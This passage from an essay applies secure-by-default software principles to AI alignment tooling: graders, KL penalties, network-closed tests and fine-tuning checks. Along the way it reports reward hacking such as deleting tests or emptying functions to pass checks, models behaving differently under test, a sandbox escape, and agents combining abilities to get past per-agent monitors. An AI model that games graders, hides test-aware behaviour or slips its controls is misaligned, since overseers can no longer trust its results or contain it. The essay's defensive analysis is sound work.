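The check takes perhaps a second and tests the machine's actual state, so it would work regardless of which company had configured the machine or what either company had assumed. It would miss a sandbox that blocks this address but allows others, so a thorough version would try several kinds of connection from every machine in the test. Unlike a content filter, it would rarely interfere with legitimate work, because a developer whose test needs the internet only has to remove the word "offline".

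## What the cases share and where alignment tools differ

Writers on AI safety have borrowed ideas from computer security for at least a decade, usually to think about attackers or about machines smarter than people. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, for example, compares the difficulty of designing a smarter-than-human AI with that of building cryptography to withstand an intelligent adversary. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google keeps well-intentioned programmers from making mistakes, which is closer to the more ordinary problem of a developer rushing to finish a clinic's assistant. Kern doesn't claim that the method works against malicious programmers.

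### Five conditions for a default that works

A machine must be able to check the property. Google wanted database queries to be "safely constructed", but Kern points out that this phrase is vague and that ordinary text carries no record of where its parts came from. The engineers instead required programmers to write the query's text themselves, a narrower rule that a compiler or a simple analysis tool can check. This rule also forbids some harmless queries, but it is workable because developers can still pass outside values separately.

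The check must also hold when people combine parts. At Google, every risky operation sits inside a module that is safe however other code calls it, so the whole program is free of that kind of error and nobody has to inspect all of it at once. Java's low-level interface for secure connections, by contrast, relied on the developers of every library built on it to remember the hostname check.

Developers keep using a protection if it causes them little trouble, and Keyczar lost users because it caused them too much. Kern thinks application programmers should almost never have to write risky code, so the platform needs to supply safe ways to do nearly everything they do.

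If someone needs an exception, other people should be able to see it. Google keeps a central list of modules that may contain risky operations, and experts review each addition. Kern notes that in a small project, a text search before each change can be enough. By contrast, a `false` among cURL's settings does not stand out to reviewers.

Finally, someone has to control the interface and have a reason to protect it. A small team at Google maintains libraries that thousands of developers use, and it can make the build fail for anyone who bypasses them. Amazon could likewise change S3 for every new bucket.

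These conditions come from a handful of cases, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known. Google itself reported many of the best results. A default can be useful without meeting every condition. Multi-factor login, for example, helps even though a caller can sometimes talk a help desk into resetting it. But a default that fails several of the conditions will probably disappoint.

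### The AI cases compared

The table applies the five conditions to the AI cases and to writing a grader, which several of those cases depend on. The entries are based on the best available or proposed design for each step, not the one most people use now.

| Step | A machine can check it | It survives combination | It costs developers little | Exceptions are visible | Someone controls and protects it | Fit |
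|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting what a model file can do | Yes | Mostly, but not for code supplied with the model | Yes, for most models | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Keeping reasoning from graders | Yes | Mostly, but copies can turn up in logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Closing a test's network | Yes | Mostly, but not for tools outside the sandbox | Yes, unless the test needs downloads | Yes | Yes | Well |
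| Testing before and after fine-tuning | Only a sample of answers | No | Yes | Yes, if the result stays with the model | Hosted services more than libraries | Partly |
| Adding safety examples to training data | Only that they are present | No, it depends on other settings | Mostly | Yes | Hosted services more than libraries | Partly |
| Filtering content | Only a classifier's estimate | No, errors add up | Not for agents | Yes, if switching off needs approval | Yes | Partly |
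| Setting a KL penalty | Only the number | No, it depends on the grader | No | No, zero looks like any other value | Yes, but many users want it off | Badly |
| Writing a grader | No | No | No | No | Only the developer | Badly |

The steps that fit well all concern the ordinary software around a model. A program can inspect a file, a grader's input or a network connection without analyzing how the model behaves. Restricting model files is not an alignment step, because it protects only the computer, which leaves two alignment steps in this group.

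Keeping a model's reasoning from graders is quite similar to Google's problem with queries. Once a program has copied the model's output elsewhere, there is no reliable record of which part was reasoning. A library that passes only the answer to the grader avoids this, but its guarantee would be weaker than Google's. Kern warns that dynamic languages often protect an object's private contents only by a naming convention. Python is a dynamic language, and developers write most training code in it, so a colleague could extract the reasoning from the library's objects.

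That hole probably doesn't matter much for careless developers. Google's own query type has a similar one, because a programmer could rebuild any text one character at a time from approved letters. Kern reports that this hasn't been a significant problem, since such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

### Why tests and filters fit only partly

A before-and-after test examines a few hundred answers, while a compiler's rule covers everything a program could do. Kern repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. A model may also behave differently during a test. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to malware that hides its harmful behaviour when it detects a virtual machine, the simulated computer on which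 analysts study it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful prompts on such tests. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning cancels out some of this effect, but only if the model recognises the test equally well both times.

Passing a test is also weak evidence of what will happen when someone connects the model to other systems. Suppose one of the clinic's agents can read patients' records but can't contact outsiders, and another can email outsiders but can't read records. Neither can leak a record by itself, but together they can, so testing each agent more carefully wouldn't help. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result needs two abilities at once, and that three abilities are enough, which in this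 example are reading, sending and leaking.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related proof that no list of individually approved agents can determine which combinations are safe. For example, suppose the clinic has two archives, each with a password split between two agents. A1 and B1 hold the halves of the first password, and A2 and B2 hold the halves of the second. A1 and B2 can't open anything together, and neither can A2 and B1, so a list that allows every harmless pair must include all four agents. But then it also allows A1 and B1, who can open the first archive.

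Filters have the same weakness if they check one message at a time. A monitor that read everything every agent received would catch more, but *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that the agents may belong to different organisations, each with its own safety system.

Adding safety examples to the training data fits the secure-by-default model only partly, for a different reason. A program can confirm that the examples are present but not that they made the model safer, so the value of this default depends on how well the model is tested afterward.

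### Why penalties and graders fit badly

The right KL coefficient depends on details of the grader that the toolmaker doesn't know.

A grader is harder still, because it is the developer's specification of what she wants. Kern distinguishes programs that don't meet their specification from programs that misuse a basic component, such as a database query. Google's method deals with misuse. It can't help a developer whose specification is itself wrong, such as one whose grader rewards deleting tests.

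A library could still catch some of the mistakes people make when writing graders. It could require the developer to supply one good and one bad answer to a sample task, and block training unless the grader scored the good one higher. That would probably have exposed the missing minus sign in TRL's documentation. The library could also stop if a grader never returned a score, which would have caught the example with the mismatched label. These checks would add very little work, although a grader could pass both and still be easy to exploit.

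### There is no agreed definition of aligned behaviour

Rust's designers could define a memory error exactly. Großmann argues that alignment has no comparable target, because people use the word for following instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which can conflict. Intentions are particularly hard to use as a target, since people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as unintended. Williams-King and colleagues are much more sympathetic to the comparison with security. They hold up memory-safe languages as a model because decades of patching C and C++ had little success. But they too acknowledge that the theorems they most want would involve things that are hard to formalise, such as human intentions.

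Kern defines safety relative to a chosen set of errors, and Rust still allows many others, so memory safety doesn't define good behaviour. A toolmaker can similarly rule out particular errors, such as exposing reasoning to a grader, without defining alignment. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. A before-and-after test requires even less, because the developer only has to decide that the new model shouldn't be worse than the original, though any faults the original had can remain.

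This answers the objection for individual slips, but it doesn't show that preventing them would achieve much. Memory errors made up most of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, so removing them made a large difference. Nobody knows what share of misaligned behaviour comes from slips that a tool could prevent. If the share is small, even perfect defaults would leave most misaligned behaviour in place.

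Großmann also cites proofs that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is computationally hard, and that no method can verify every program. The second limit also applies to ordinary software. Rust's compiler avoids this limit by rejecting any program it can't verify, including some harmless ones, and the programmer rewrites the code until it passes. Nobody has a practical way to rewrite a large model's weights until a checker can verify how the model will behave.

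Williams-King and colleagues discuss a way around this, in which the model supplies a proof that a proposed action is harmless and a simple program checks the proof. People could then rely on the result without understanding the model. But someone would still have to define "harmless" precisely, so this is a research programme, not something a library could offer today.

### Training can push against a constraint

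A model in training changes in response to anything that affects its score, whereas a program doesn't change in response to the compiler's checks. The designer of an alignment library therefore can't assume that a check will keep working, which makes alignment look harder than security.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison because he thinks security is harder than alignment. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to adopt a "security mindset". In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies that a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. He thinks a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't search for ways to defeat it.

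Pope is right that training has no intentions, and his argument suits ordinary fine-tuning well, because no one is searching for the harmless examples that do most damage to a model's refusals. It suits reinforcement learning less well. Suppose the code-repair model deletes the tests once in every 1,000 attempts, and the grader catches 99% of these deletions. Over a million attempts, about ten deletions will earn a reward. If those ten have something in common, such as emptying the test file instead of removing it, training will make that method more common, and the grader will catch a smaller share of later deletions. Training can therefore weaken a grader as an attacker would, even though no one is attacking it.

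Protections should therefore not depend on the training score wherever possible. A KL penalty is part of what training optimizes, so training can still favor an exploit that adds more to the score than the penalty takes away. A closed network doesn't depend on the score, and the model can get out only through a flaw, as OpenAI's models did. Hiding the model's reasoning from graders falls between the two, because it removes the direct pressure on the chain of thought but not the indirect effect of training on answers.

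AI now writes some programs, and it can also game a compiler's checks. During Bun's move to Rust, copies of Claude got rid of compiler errors by emptying the faulty functions. This satisfied Rust's rules, which don't require a function to do anything useful. Exact rules can hold up against such gaming, but the developer still needs another way to check that the program does what she wants.

### A default may give false assurance

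The word "safe" in a Keras option made people trust the option more than they should have. A developer who sees that a model has passed a safety test may likewise stop worrying about it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that current alignment methods are good for developing chatbots but bad for developing products with safety guarantees. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the broader argument that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and calls claims about a component without a context of use "merely technical artifice".

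The value of a default depends on what developers would have done without it. Suppose fine-tuning has damaged the models of 100 developers. Twenty of them would test carefully and find the damage in 90% of cases, and the other 80 wouldn't test at all, so 18 damaged models would be found. An automatic test that detects half of the cases would find 50, even if the careful developers stopped doing their own tests because of it. It would do overall harm only if it detected fewer than 18% of cases and everyone relied on it.

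A weak KL penalty could easily be that bad, because it may prevent almost nothing. A before-and-after test for lost refusals is much more likely to be worth having. Toolmakers can also reduce the risk by naming a protection after what it does, as PyTorch did with "weights only", and by listing what a test didn't cover.

Some writers would consider any such default inadequate. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety must allow none, because it might be impossible to recover from a single failure of a superintelligent system. They also think this standard is unachievable. But they consider failures of narrow AI about as serious as failures in cybersecurity, and a clinic's appointment assistant is narrow AI. Fewer failures would be a real improvement for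 such an assistant, though Großmann points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times.

### A shared default may spread a shared mistake

When a popular library has a bad default, thousands of projects can get the same fault on the same day. The change to TRL's KL penalty reached other tools that way, and Android's encryption default reached nearly half of the apps researchers analysed.

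Developers left to choose for themselves, however, often make the same choice. PyCrypto's users copied the same weak cipher from the same tutorials, and people who train models copy coefficients from published recipes. A shared default at least gives experts one place to find and correct a mistake.

A faulty default is harder to correct in a model than in a program. A company that uses a faulty encryption library can often fix its product by installing the next version, though it may also have to deal with data already encrypted. A model trained with a faulty default keeps the damage after the developer upgrades the library, so she has to retrain or repair it. Other people may meanwhile have trained their own models on its output. This is probably the most important practical difference between software defaults and training defaults, and it justifies more caution about changing the latter.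 A library's maintainers could try a new default on several models before releasing it. They could also have the library save its version and settings with every trained model, so that people can find the affected ones later.

A second protection can limit the damage from a mistake in the first. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws this lesson from cybersecurity, along with the practices of updating continually, monitoring for unusual behaviour and not automatically trusting any component. But the protections have to fail in different ways. If a content filter and a safety test each miss 10% of problems independently, 1% will get past both, but if they rely on the same judge model and share its blind spots, nearly 10% could.

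### Maintainers answer to users who want performance

If a new default slows training or lowers a benchmark score, a library's users quickly notice and complain to its maintainers. The patients who later talk to the clinic's assistant don't complain to them, because they have never heard of the library. TRL's maintainers had respectable reasons for turning the KL penalty off, but maintainers in their position face little pressure to turn it back on. Software vendors have neglected security under similar incentives.

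Kern's earlier *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) argues that responsibility for safety should move to the languages, libraries, build tools and production platforms that developers use. Google can do this because it owns most of these and suffers much of the harm when its products fail. An open-source maintainer controls only the library, and people who are annoyed enough by a protection can remove it from their own copy of the code.

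This objection is convincing mainly for protections that reduce performance. Hiding a model's reasoning from graders and testing the model before and after fine-tuning both require few resources and don't stop the model from learning its task. Some protections can even attract users for reasons unrelated to safety, as safetensors did by loading files faster.

Organisations that bear the consequences can also supply some of the missing pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to explain publicly how graders came to see their models' reasoning, so both have a reason to build a stricter interface into their own training software. A clinic can't do that, but it can ask a supplier for the model's test record before buying an assistant. If enough customers did this, maintainers would hear from users who wanted the test on by default.
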